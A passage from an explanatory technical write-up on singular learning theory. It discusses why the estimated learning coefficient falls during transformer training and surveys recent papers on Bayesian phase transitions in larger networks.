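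The constants can easily be large enough in a transformer. If α gives way to β at a million examples and λ is 10 lower at β, the constants must favor α by 10 × log(1,000,000), or about 138. A standard normal prior provides this if the sum of squared weights is 276 higher at β than at α, which is less than 0.0001 per weight in a model with 3 million weights. The prior could therefore supply an antecedent for almost any fall in λ, so the hypothesis would rule out few such transitions. In the regression transformer the prior might instead favor β, since weights that collapse to zero are more probable under it, unless others grow to compensate.

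Another possibility is that the transformer did not change phase. In the toy model, the pentagon's dead feature can drift without changing the loss. A transformer might similarly drift towards weights with more unused parts, which would lower λ̂ while the network stayed in one phase. The hypothesis would then not apply, because it covers only transitions between phases. A catalogue of critical points would make it possible to tell the two cases apart, but there is none for the regression transformer.

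The fall could also come from the estimator. At the coarse scales used for transformers, λ̂ depends on how steeply the loss rises as well as on how many directions matter, so it can fall just because the loss rises less steeply. Hoogland and colleagues found that late in the third stage the curvature was rising while λ̂ was still falling, which is evidence against this being the whole explanation. They point out that a lower λ at constant loss would lower the free energy, but they treat a full theory of these stages as an open problem. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics doesn't provide one either, because complexity only grows in its standard examples.

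### Posterior transitions outside the toy model

Some theoretical work since 2023 studies the posterior of larger networks. *Sharp Feature-Learning Transitions and Bayes-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws in Extensive-Width Networks* (2026) finds a threshold for learning each feature in very wide networks. For activation functions whose signal does not show up in simple linear or quadratic statistics, the posterior recovers a feature, at least partly, only above its threshold. This is a Bayesian phase transition in a network much larger than the toy model, though the paper leaves part of the derivation unproven and does not use the learning coefficient. *Phase Transitions in Attention*, the theory of copying heads, also studies the posterior rather than ordinary training.

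Neither paper tests whether a transition in ordinary SGD has an underlying Bayesian transition. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, from January 2026, describes the state of the theory much as Murfet did in 2023. It says that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, citing the toy model, and calls the link to stages of SGD training in transformers a conjecture.
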